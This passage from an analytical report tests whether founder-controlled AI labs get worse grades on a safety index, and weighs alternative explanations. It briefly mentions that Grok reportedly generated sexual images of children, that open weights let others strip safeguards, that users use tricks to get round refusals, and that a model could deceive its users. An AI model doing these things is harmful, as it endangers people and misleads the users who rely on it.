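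Those odds assume that a researcher chose the groups before seeing the grades. Founder control has several reasonable definitions, and the choice among them changes the result. Anthropic's October 2026 share filing is a reason to count it as founder-controlled, and Google DeepMind could count too, through Alphabet's two founders.

| Labs counted as founder-controlled | Their average score | Average of the rest | Chance of ranks at least this bad for founders |
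|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | 0.81 | 2.32 | 1 in 20 |
| Those three and Anthropic | 1.28 | 2.15 | 4 in 15 |
| Those four and Google DeepMind | 1.42 | 2.28 | 1 in 3 |

Founder-controlled labs have the lower average in every row, but from the second row on, luck could easily explain the difference. If Anthropic is counted as founder-controlled, the group includes both the first- and last-ranked of the six labs. That looks more like the finance finding that powerful founders have more extreme results than like evidence that founders are careless. But four labs chosen at random from the six would include both the first and the last 40% of the time.

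Counting Anthropic as founder-controlled reverses the order of the groups on some measures. Among the four of these labs that answered the institute's survey, Meta has the lowest governance grade. But if Anthropic is grouped with Meta, the two average 2.15, against 1.85 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The evidence for the grades ended in June, when Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes, so Anthropic's high score in the second row doesn't reflect its conduct under the new structure. Researchers could use later editions of the index to compare Anthropic before and after the change, much as Kim and colleagues compared firms that switched share structures. But Anthropic also listed on the stock market in November, and any change in its conduct could result from the listing instead.

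### Other explanations for the pattern

The grades track the labs' age at least as closely as their type of control. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all began in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. If age and grades were unrelated, the chance of the three youngest taking the bottom three places would be 1 in 84. Young labs have had less time to hire safety staff and write policies. But Anthropic, founded only in 2021, came first, and patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the grades.

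Founders' beliefs could shape both a lab's structure and its conduct. Anthropic's founders wanted a lab that put more weight on safety, and they created a trust to protect that aim. Their beliefs may therefore explain both the trust and the lab's good grades, which is another form of the selection problem. Founders' public statements are a weaker guide to a lab's conduct. Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, yet reviewers found xAI largely silent on policy.

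DeepSeek's low score may partly reflect conditions in China, where companies work under binding national rules and official standards and make fewer voluntary safety promises than American companies do. The institute explained this to its reviewers, but all three Chinese labs still scored below 1. Without DeepSeek, the pattern is that Meta and xAI are the bottom two of five labs, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

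Open release also affects the comparison. Meta used to publish the weights of its leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, and DeepSeek still does. A lab that publishes its weights has little reason to guard them and can't easily stop others from training the safeguards away. Three of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used concern the security of weights, and Meta met none of them while Microsoft met two. Without those three, the companies would tie at 20 out of 27, so open release could account for the whole gap between Meta, which its founder controls, and Microsoft, which is widely held.

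The scores also depend on how much companies disclose. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had published about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek answered the institute's survey, so they missed a chance to supply evidence, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. Like records of fines, the scores reflect both how firms behave and what outsiders can see.

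Disclosure probably doesn't fully explain the low grades, though. The index's grades for current harms rely more on model tests and reported incidents, and the same three labs come last of the six, with a D− for Meta and DeepSeek and an F for xAI. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children. By contrast, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C− for current harms, well above their overall grades, so limited disclosure may have lowered their overall grades more.

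The index also partly measures control itself, because one indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. This raises the scores of labs with a trust or a nonprofit in charge. But the six labs rank in the same order when the entire governance domain is excluded, so this indicator doesn't produce the pattern.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm their claims, so scores based on disclosure may become less reliable. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests models directly. It measures how well they refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals, while still answering harmless ones. A lab can't improve that score by publishing more documents, but it could score well and still release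 a model that deceives its users.
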